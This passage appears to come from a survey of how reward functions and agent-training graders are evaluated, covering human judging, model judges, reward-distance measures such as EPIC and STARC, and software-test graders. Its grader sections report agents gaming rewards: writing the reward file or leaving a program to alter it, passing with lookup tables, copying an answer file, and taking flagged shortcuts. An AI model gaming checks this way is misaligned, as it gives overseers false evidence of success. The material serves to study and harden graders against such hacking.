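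A low correlation doesn't show whether the people or the benchmark was wrong, but comparing their average scores helps. On the tasks with a patient, people gave higher scores than the benchmark. They were probably wrong, because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right spot. On HumanoidBench, people gave much lower scores than the benchmark. The reward was at fault there, because it gives credit for upright forward movement that people did not regard as walking or crawling.

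Force is the clearest example of what video hides. An arm resting on a patient's skin can look much the same as one pressing with 3 kilonewtons, and the simulator's force reading is needed to tell them apart. The painful scratch is therefore good evidence against relying on people who only watch, as well as against the reference reward. Speed is also hard to judge, especially when a robot moves in an unfamiliar way. BIRD recommends giving a model used as a judge such measurements along with the video. They would presumably help people too, but someone has to decide which measurements matter, and omitting one causes the same problem as omitting a term from a reward.

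BASALT largely avoids this problem because most of what matters in Minecraft is visible. But the recording shows only what the agent is looking at, so a judge could miss damage to the village behind the agent.

### Cost and repeatability

Shah and colleagues expected human evaluation to cost about $100 per entry. The 2022 evaluation cost $14,849, or about $870 for each of the 17 agents and $4.87 per comparison.

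Small differences between agents are expensive to detect. Suppose one agent would, in the long run, win 55 per cent of the comparisons that don't end in a draw. A researcher would need about 780 such comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If 44 per cent of answers are draws, as on the house task, comparing two agents on one task would take about 1,400 pairs of videos and cost about $6,800. Many of those judgements would be about the same few recordings, since the organisers used only about ten worlds per task. Paying for more judges reduces the noise in the judging but adds no evidence about how the agents behave in other worlds.

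The public leaderboard in the 2021 competition had too few comparisons to rank the teams reliably. Volunteers and participants judged the entries during the contest, but the final ranking, based on thousands of paid comparisons, was completely different. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Shah, Wang and colleagues think that even the order of the top three might change if someone repeated the evaluation. Those teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the fourth scored 0.05, so the gap below third place is much more trustworthy than the order above it. Shah, Wang and colleagues advise future organisers to allow three months for the evaluation.

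Quality control adds to the work. In 2022, workers needed at least 10,000 accepted tasks, an acceptance rate of 99 per cent and a pass on a Minecraft quiz. The organisers still threw out 417 answers, about 12 per cent, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant justifications.

The dataset includes the videos, so later researchers can compare a new agent with the 17 recorded agents without having people judge those 17 against each other again. People still have to judge the new agent against the recorded ones, and their standards may differ from those of the 2022 workers.

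Human judging is therefore practical for a final comparison of a few agents, but not for the thousands of policies that a reward search produces. BIRD's main experiments trained about 55,000 policies, and a single comparison for each would cost around $270,000 at the BASALT price.

### Models as judges

One way to save money is to have a vision-language model judge the videos. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4o to do this for Minecraft. The model first writes criteria for the task under six headings, including creativity and whether the agent recognises its own errors. It then scores frames from the video against those criteria. The scores agreed with human ratings 91.5 per cent of the time. On a test with 30 samples, the model cost about an eighth as much as people and was nearly five times faster. Scoring without first writing criteria worked less well.

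Other recent work reports similar agreement. In *AgencyBench* (2026), model judges and four human experts scored 50 tasks against the same rubrics, with a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some tasks involved matters of taste, such as the look of a game. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) reports 88.3 per cent exact agreement between a model and the majority of human annotators on 100 recorded agent attempts.

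These averages are encouraging, but they may come mostly from easy cases, such as telling a finished house from an agent that walks into a wall. Ranking good methods depends on close cases, where BIRD's results are more worrying. Its judge, Claude Opus 5, was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies and slightly more accurate on middling ones. On the policies with the highest benchmark scores, however, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people.

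Part of that gap could come from the model correctly marking down a flailing humanoid that the benchmark rewards. But the human raters also disliked the flailing, and their ratings stayed much closer to the benchmark. In BIRD's reward searches, the model also received only 20 still frames from each attempt. A full attempt lasted 500 steps on Meta-World and 1,000 on the other suites, so the model saw one step in 25 or one in 50 and could easily miss a brief jerk or a short, painful push.

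A model may also give a score when it has no basis for one. In the BIRD study, the judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves, and then had to render them again. Milani and colleagues want automated judges for quick feedback during development, but their rules for BASALT still require people to make the final comparison.

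## Comparing reward functions directly, without training a policy

A person who watches a robot drop a cube cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the learning algorithm made poor use of a good reward. Some researchers therefore evaluate the reward without training a policy on it. They calculate how far it is from a reward they trust, or how closely it agrees with a person's ranking of recorded attempts. This is most useful for rewards learned from data, because these are usually neural networks, which nobody can check by reading them.

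### What a trained policy can hide

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and examine some rollouts. Gleave and colleagues point out that this test can accept a wrong reward or reject a correct one. A correct reward can fail the test because the algorithm didn't learn from it, as happened in most runs with the exact sparse reward for opening a cabinet door.

Testing a learned reward by training a policy on it can also miss errors in the reward. Suppose an agent can go to A, B or C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A every time, so the reward looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least. More rollouts in the original environment would not have revealed the mistake.

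### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

A simple way to compare two rewards is to calculate both on a sample of transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and measure how strongly they correlate. Multiplying a reward by 10 or adding 5 to every step doesn't change the correlation, which is convenient because neither changes the best policy in an endless task. But potential-based shaping can change every value of a reward without changing the best policy, so two rewards with the same best policy may correlate poorly.

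Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the shaping before it correlates. It converts each reward R to a *canonical form*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and M is the average of m over all states. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move, which changes m(s) by −Φ(s) plus a constant. Subtracting m(s) therefore cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaped reward, adding γm(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′), and the last term cancels the constants.

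A simple example is an environment with two states, A and B, and one action. The original reward is 1 for arriving in B and 0 for arriving in A. The shaped version uses a potential of 0 at A and 2 at B. The discount factor is 0.9, and all states and moves are equally likely.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
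| B to A | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For the move from A to B, the shaped reward is 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 2.8. The average shaped reward is 1.4 for leaving A, −0.6 for leaving B, and 0.4 overall. The canonical value is therefore 2.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5.

The last step turns the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the example, the raw rewards correlate at about 0.81, which would give a distance of 0.31, but their canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

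### The guarantee and its condition

A small distance is useful only if it says something about behaviour. Gleave and colleagues prove that it limits *regret*, which is how much true return is lost by following the best policy for the other reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D ÷ (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K describes how well the sample covers the moves made by each reward's best policy. At every step, no move may be more than K times as likely under either policy as it is in the sample. If either policy makes a move that the sample leaves out, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply.

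The limit on regret is also very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.9 and K is 10, the limit is 1,600 times the distance. Returns in this environment must lie between −10 and 10, so regret can never exceed 20, and the limit is informative only when the distance is below 0.0125.

Researchers use the distance to rank rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, using moves from an agent acting at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained policies on each reward, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

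| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return, same maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
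| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separates the two learned rewards that produced good policies from the two that did not. The method that learns from demonstrations trains a policy alongside its reward, and in the original maze these policies scored −5.4 and −5.1. A researcher who judged the rewards by those policies would have accepted both, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed.

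Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. Random agents rarely reach that spot and experts never go near it, so the reward looks almost perfect with either sample, and only the mixture exposes the flaw. This is a serious weakness in practice, because a policy trained on a flawed reward will tend to end up in the states where the reward is too high, and an engineer may have no recordings of those states.

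### DARD: leaving out impossible moves

EPIC's canonical form averages the reward over moves from each state to every other state, including impossible moves. A reward that an engineer wrote as a formula gives a sensible number for any pair of states, but a learned reward has been trained only on moves that did happen, so its value for an impossible move could be anything. That value still goes into the EPIC average. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

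DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) instead uses a model that predicts where each action leads. It averages over the predicted next states, so almost all of the moves are possible. The rest of the calculation is the same.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" compares the EPIC and DARD distances on Reacher, in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. Policies trained on a reward learned from labels had an average return of 82.3, while those trained on a reward learned from preferences had 32.8. When computed on moves from a random agent, the EPIC distances from the true reward were 0.182 for the first reward and 0.165 for the second, so the worse reward appeared closer. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064. But the second reward's DARD distance was only 28 per cent larger, while its return was 60 per cent lower, so an engineer who saw only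 the distances would not have expected such a large drop.

DARD also assumes that the environment will keep behaving as the model predicts. Unlike EPIC, it ignores moves that are impossible now but might become possible elsewhere. It also works badly when every move from a state earns nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues mention that this happens in robotics when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, for example with distance to a goal.

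### STARC: limits on regret from both sides

A small EPIC distance limits regret, but a large one doesn't mean that regret will be high. If every action led to a random state, for instance, all policies would do equally well however different the rewards were. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) obtains a guarantee in both directions by calculating the distance for one particular environment.

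STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with three steps: put each reward in canonical form, divide it by its size, and measure how far apart the results are. One version of the canonical form is

C(R)(s, a) = the average over next states s′ of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the potentials cancel as they do in EPIC. Averaging over next states removes another harmless difference. If an action leads to B or C with equal probability, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for C gives every policy the same expected return as a reward of 0.5 for either. EPIC can put these two rewards some distance apart, but under STARC the distance is 0.

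A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. For other pairs, suppose someone replaces a policy with another that the second reward rates at least as highly. Let w be the most true return that this could lose, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. Then

L × D ≤ w ≤ U × D

where L and U are positive constants for the environment. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

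Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither limit when losses are measured this way. For example, two rewards could assign the same enormous values to impossible moves and exactly opposite values to possible ones. The enormous values can dominate the correlation and bring the EPIC distance close to 0, even though the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other.

Any other distance with both an upper and a lower limit agrees with STARC to within constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between rewards. That seems too strong for practical purposes, since L and U may be far apart, and two distances that agree to within a constant factor can still rank rewards differently by how close they are to the true reward.

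In their experiments, STARC did correlate better with regret than EPIC and DARD. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC above. A different measure of size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

The distance is harder to measure in larger environments because it has to be estimated from samples. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The five rewards were still in the expected order, but an error that large makes the guarantee meaningless, because the guarantee depends on the actual distance.

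### When the data cover few of the moves

Recordings usually contain only a small share of the moves that these calculations require. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with a 10-by-10 grid, whose 100 states give at least 10,000 possible pairs of starting and next states. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 different moves, and a short recording will contain even fewer. If the rewards for the other moves are unknown, the averages in EPIC and DARD no longer cancel the shaping properly.

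SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) adds further averages to the canonical form so that more of the shaping cancels when the sample is incomplete. Its tests included the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. In one experiment, rewards were inferred from the behaviour of different agents, and the distances were used to identify which agent each reward came from. SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards from the same agent, and larger distances between rewards from different agents, than earlier measures did. This is useful for telling agents apart, but the experiment doesn't test whether a reward would train a good policy.

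Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to STARC's use of V because estimating it takes repeated calculation, and these methods are meant to avoid computationally intensive training. The objection is partly valid in large environments, although estimating the return of one fixed policy is usually easier than searching for the best policy.

### Using a person's ranking instead of a true reward

All of these distances need a trusted reward to measure from. A benchmark has one, but many real applications do not, as Yu, Wan and colleagues observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and looking for clusters among them, since a result that many methods reach is more likely to be correct. But if all the models learned from the same people, they may share the same mistakes.

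Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's ranking of rollouts. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well that ranking agrees with the order of the returns that a reward gives to the same rollouts:

coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

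In their example, a reward gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

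The coefficient counts every pair equally, though some matter much more than others. A reward that ranked the parked car above the safe drive but ordered the other five pairs correctly would also score 0.67, yet a car trained on it would never move. Ties also lower the coefficient. Suppose a person ranks 12 attempts, three of them successful, from best to worst. Without discounting, a sparse reward that gives 1 for each success ties all the successes with each other and all the failures with each other. Its coefficient is only 0.64, even though it specifies the goal correctly.

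Potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient in an endless task if the rollouts in each pair start from the same state. The rollouts also need to be varied, and Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small test environment, coefficients based on 12 rollouts correlated strongly with those based on 1,200, so a person may not have to rank many. A task with more ways to fail would probably require more rollouts.

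### Two studies with reward designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards, using 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and a version of the grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Participants saw a ranking of 12 rollouts, which they believed came from an expert, and then chose between pairs of reward functions. Each participant did this under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficients added, and with both the coefficients and a plot comparing the rankings. To find out which reward in each pair was better, the researchers trained three algorithms on both, with a range of settings and ten seeds.

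| Information shown | Better reward chosen | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Six of the 11 participants did no better than chance when they had only the reward functions. Participants took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time an expert would need to rank the rollouts.

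Participants could do well simply by choosing the reward with the higher coefficient, so the result is stronger evidence about the coefficient than about the participants. In this environment, the reward with the higher coefficient usually trained better policies. But the ranking was actually generated from the task metric, so it had none of the inconsistencies or changes of mind that a human expert would introduce. An engineer who already has a reliable task metric also has less need for the coefficient.

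A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners had to set all eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Five participants saw the return that their current weights gave to each clip, and the other six also saw the coefficient.

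Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent in the group without it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the difference was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The results for the five participants without the coefficient are consistent with one person's lander always succeeding and the other four never succeeding. One more participant whose lander always succeeded would have doubled that group's average. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, although the effect is in the same direction as in the first study.

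The work was still slow, with participants adjusting their weights 44 times on average when they had the coefficient and 50 times when they didn't. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program choose the weights that best matched the 148 preferences, using a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on those rewards landed successfully 70 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for agents trained on the game's own reward. Once a program has fitted a reward to a set of preferences, a high coefficient on the same preferences is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good, so an evaluation needs new preferences.

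### Assessing rewards for slow simulators

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare five methods that learn rewards on three simulated movement tasks. The paper's own method scored highest on two of them, with 0.72 for a walker and 0.63 for a humanoid that has to stand. On the third, a running task, it scored 0.60, while an older method scored 0.88.

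Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill used the coefficient in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) because training a policy on every reward would have taken too much computation. Their simulated tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetes patient and controlling vehicles on a motorway. One attempt at the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps. Their method has language models propose what the reward should measure, then learns the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes. They compared it with asking a language model to write the reward directly.

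For each task, they treated two known rewards as the truth and calculated how well each new reward ranked 500 rollouts. With one of the insulin rewards and a description of the aims that a careful person might write, the coefficient was 0.85 for their method and 0.27 for the reward that the language model wrote directly. In the traffic task, with a similar description, their method did worse than the directly written reward on one of the two known rewards (−0.03 compared with 0.27).

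The 500 rollouts came from policies at different stages of training on the true reward. This gives a reasonable mixture of good and bad attempts, but it leaves out behaviour that a policy trained on one of the *new* rewards might discover. A reward with a loophole like the one in Mirage could rank all 500 correctly and still lead a policy to behaviour that appears in none of them. The evaluation also still required some training, because the rollouts came from policies trained on the true reward, but it didn't have to train a policy on each candidate.

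### Correct rewards that are hard to learn from

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aimed for rewards that match the true one, which is a different goal from finding rewards that can train policies. In the cube task, for example, the sparse reward and its potential-shaped version have an EPIC distance of 0, but an untrained arm learns much more easily from the shaped version. EPIC, DARD and STARC all ignore this kind of shaping by design. This makes them better at testing whether a reward is correct, but they don't measure the difference that matters most when training time is limited.

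A reward distance therefore helps someone comparing algorithms mainly to diagnose failures. If a policy fails and its reward is far from the true one, the reward is a likely cause. If the reward is close to the true one and the sample covered the relevant moves, the algorithm may be at fault, or the reward may give it too little to learn from. Telling those two explanations apart still requires training another algorithm on the same reward, or the same algorithm on a shaped version. Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting EPIC distances as a supplement to the results of trained policies.

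## Checking outcomes with programs and rubrics

Much of the work people do on a computer produces a result that a program can inspect, such as repaired code or a finished spreadsheet. The fifth way to compare methods uses only such tasks. A *grader*, which is a program or a model following a written rubric, marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and this mark is the reward. This approach dominates the training of language-model agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and use websites.

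*Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that in mathematics and programming, solving a problem is often much harder than checking the solution, so a simple grader can train an agent far more capable than itself. In creative writing, policy and healthcare, however, it is easy to set a task but hard to check the result.

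### Environments, tasks and graders

A language-model agent's environment consists of the actions it can take and whatever determines their effects, such as files and programs. A task adds an instruction and a grader to this environment.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen language models, describes how to turn a repair that programmers have already made into a task:

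1. Find a change to a public software project that fixed a reported problem.
2. Separate the repair itself from the tests that the programmers added with it.
3. Restore the code to its state before the repair, inside a sealed-off copy of a computer system.
4. Confirm that the tests fail on the old code and pass once the original repair is in place.

The agent receives the problem report and the old code. It can repair the code in any way, and it gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

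Barber and Denain, who wrote about this industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, describe a spreadsheet task in which the agent must make a pivot table of revenue by region and the grader compares it with a reference solution. Someone still has to decide what counts as a match. A strict comparison might reject a correct table that lists the regions in another order. A comparison that checks only the totals would accept numbers typed in by hand, which won't update when the data change.

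### How a pass or a failure becomes a learning signal

A common training algorithm for these agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, use it with eight attempts per task to train agents that work by typing commands. Attempt i has the *advantage*

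A(i) = (r(i) − m) ÷ σ

where r(i) is its reward, m is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If two of the eight attempts pass, m is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the agent learns nothing from the task. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 2.65, so a false positive among seven real failures influences training more than either of two real successes would.

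If an agent passes a task with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both a pass and a failure with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, this is 15 per cent for a group of eight and 73 per cent for a group of 64. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task's value for training therefore depends on the agent. A strong model might learn almost nothing from a collection of tasks that would teach a weak one a great deal, so a comparison of training methods on one model is limited evidence of how they would compare on another.

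### What people in the industry say

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments, half in calls and half in writing. Most reported prices were between $200 and $2,000 per task. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000, and a detailed copy of a product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. Training on a task may cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, a company in the field, estimates about $2,400 of computing per task, so buying a cheap task with a bad grader can waste more money than it saves.

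The interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. The interviewees also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality. Finding experts was apparently easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they weren't having a language model do it. Many of these people sell environments and have an interest in saying that quality is expensive, but independent audits give their claims considerable support.

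### Reward engineering inside the grader

With a grader, the reward formula is trivial, and the designer doesn't have to weigh a step of reaching against a step of holding. The designer still has to decide which tests to write, how exact a number must be and which file formats to accept. These decisions determine what the agent learns, just as the weights did in the cube task.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) requires a grader to accept any reasonable format if the instruction doesn't specify one, test every requirement in the task, and keep the test data where the agent can't change it.

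*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, shows how much work the last of these can take. At first the agent had full administrator rights in the container where the grader later ran, so it could write the reward file in advance or leave a program running that changed the reward after grading. The developers removed those rights and sealed the file. They also found that some graders tested a fixed sample of cases, so an agent could pass them with a lookup table of 25 entries. Before a task enters training, its grader must now reject empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers.

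### One grader for both the reward and the score

When the same test suite supplies both the training reward and the reported score, failures that the tests wrongly pass are also counted as successes in the score. This happened with the reference rewards for walking and crawling.

*The Verification Horizon* compares two versions of a model called Qwen-Turbo on three software-repair benchmarks. One version was trained with a *behaviour monitor*, which reads the full record of each attempt and penalises shortcuts such as looking up the original repair online. The other was trained without it. The first two rows of the table are averages across the three benchmarks, and the third row is the sum of the first two.

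| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Training without the monitor scores 7.7 points higher than training with it on the tests alone, but 20.3 points lower if the flagged passes count as failures.

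The second comparison has its own weakness, because the same monitor was used in training and to choose which passes to exclude. Some of the apparent improvement could come from shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect. The developers tried to limit this by having another agent review recent attempts and add new kinds of shortcut to the monitor's list, but a check not used in training would be more convincing.

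Testing on new tasks may not reveal a flawed reward if those tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, an agent received partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. Its scores rose on the training tasks and on similar tasks held back for evaluation, but its results on outside benchmarks got worse. The agent had apparently learned to satisfy some of the tests and then stop.

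### A false positive and a false negative

Yao and colleagues also examined individual attempts from TMax, a collection of about 14,400 computer-generated tasks. In one task, the agent had to reconstruct the text of a news ticker from a video. It extracted the frames and tried to read the text, but its version had a similarity of 0.368 to the correct answer, and the grader required 0.85. The agent could calculate the similarity because the correct answer was in a file it could open. It copied that file and received full reward.

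Another grader rejected a correct calculation. The instruction gave the formula p = (1 − e⁻ˣ) × p₀, where p₀ was the prior probability. For x = 2.99 and p₀ = 0.7, the agent correctly reported 0.664799. The grader compared this with an incorrect expected value, 0.664815, and the difference was larger than the permitted error, so the reward was 0.

### How often graders are wrong

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested how many graders accept a wrong solution by having a language model write incorrect repairs and running them against each task's own tests. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, an incorrect repair passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and on 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training collection. These results are often quoted as 28.5 and 25 per cent.

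A later version lowers the first figure to 11 of 49, or 22.4 per cent, because on three tasks the supposedly incorrect repair turned out to be the correct one. The R2E-Gym figure is less certain because the repairs were not saved. The sample is also small. All 49 tasks come from two software projects, and even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 36 per cent.

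The result depends heavily on how hard someone tries to fool the tests. In one run, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got an incorrect repair past them on 28 of the 49 tasks. It had seen part of the correct repair, which an agent in training would not see. Without that help, its success rate was 32 per cent. A future agent may therefore fool tests that today's agent does not.

How often agents submit wrong solutions that pass is a separate question. Rajan examined 1,344 passing repairs by five leading models on the public leaderboard of another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9 per cent. This is a minimum, because Rajan counted a repair as wrong only if it broke a stated requirement when run and three model reviews judged it wrong. Rajan also cites another audit, TestJack, which rejected 43.5 per cent of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The two audits used different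 models, attempts and standards of proof, but their estimates are so far apart that the real share of wrong passes remains very uncertain.

Mistakes in the other direction are common too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looks for tests that reject a reasonable alternative repair. Two language models wrote and ran the alternatives, but the models themselves judged which ones were reasonable. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) tests R2E-Gym with plausible but wrong repairs. *Veritas* (2026) covers several kinds of work, and one grader in it accepted an analysis in which random numbers had replaced the patients' survival times.

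| Tasks | Error | How many tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Accepts a wrong repair | 11 of 49 | Rajan |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Accepts a wrong repair | 23 of 100 | Rajan |
| R2E-Gym | Accepts a wrong repair | Nearly a third | *Arctic-SWE* |
| SWE-Gym | Rejects a reasonable repair | 1,091 of 2,265 | *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* |
| Agents' Last Exam | Either error | 27 of 82 | *Veritas* |
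| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Accepts a wrong result | 2 of 62 | Rajan |

Software tests probably do badly here because programmers wrote them to confirm that the repair they came with works, not to judge every other repair an agent might try.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the predecessor of the V2 in the table, are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the top-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks, since only about 70 per cent are sound.

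Accurate graders are possible. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 100 tasks that use scientific software. The graders accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. In all six rejections, the surface was correct but the software had divided it into a different mesh of small polygons. However, the auditors made the invalid outputs themselves, so an agent with thousands of attempts might find errors they didn't think of.

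Correcting a bad grader is also hard. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests to reject the wrong repairs, 65 of the 105 tests failed on the correct repair. In one run, a model acting as judge marked seven tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

### When no agent solves a task

A task that every agent fails may be very hard, or its grader may reject every correct answer. The K2-Horizon developers ran four attempts at each task and found that false scores of zero out of four came mainly from mistakes shared by the reference solution and the grader. If both use the same wrong formula, the reference solution passes and the task looks sound, but an agent that uses the right formula fails. The developers therefore trust a zero only after an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem.

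Some scores of zero reflect real mistakes. On one task in materials science, all four attempts divided by 1,000 to convert a unit when they should have multiplied. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly warns that five training runs that share one wrong convention will produce only zeros. Someone has to look at the attempts to tell whether a zero reflects a real mistake.

In *The Verification Horizon*, poor tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved. A researcher who builds a difficult benchmark by keeping only the unsolved tasks will therefore also keep many of the broken ones.

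False failures also affect scores on benchmarks in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit of five such benchmarks, which found that 15.3 per cent of 150 sampled failures were really successes.

### Rubrics for work without a single right answer

A report or a web page can be good in many different ways, so a grader can't compare it with one reference solution. A *rubric* lists separate criteria, such as "the menu opens when the user clicks on it", and a model checks them one by one. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) defines a strict reward for this case:

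R = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

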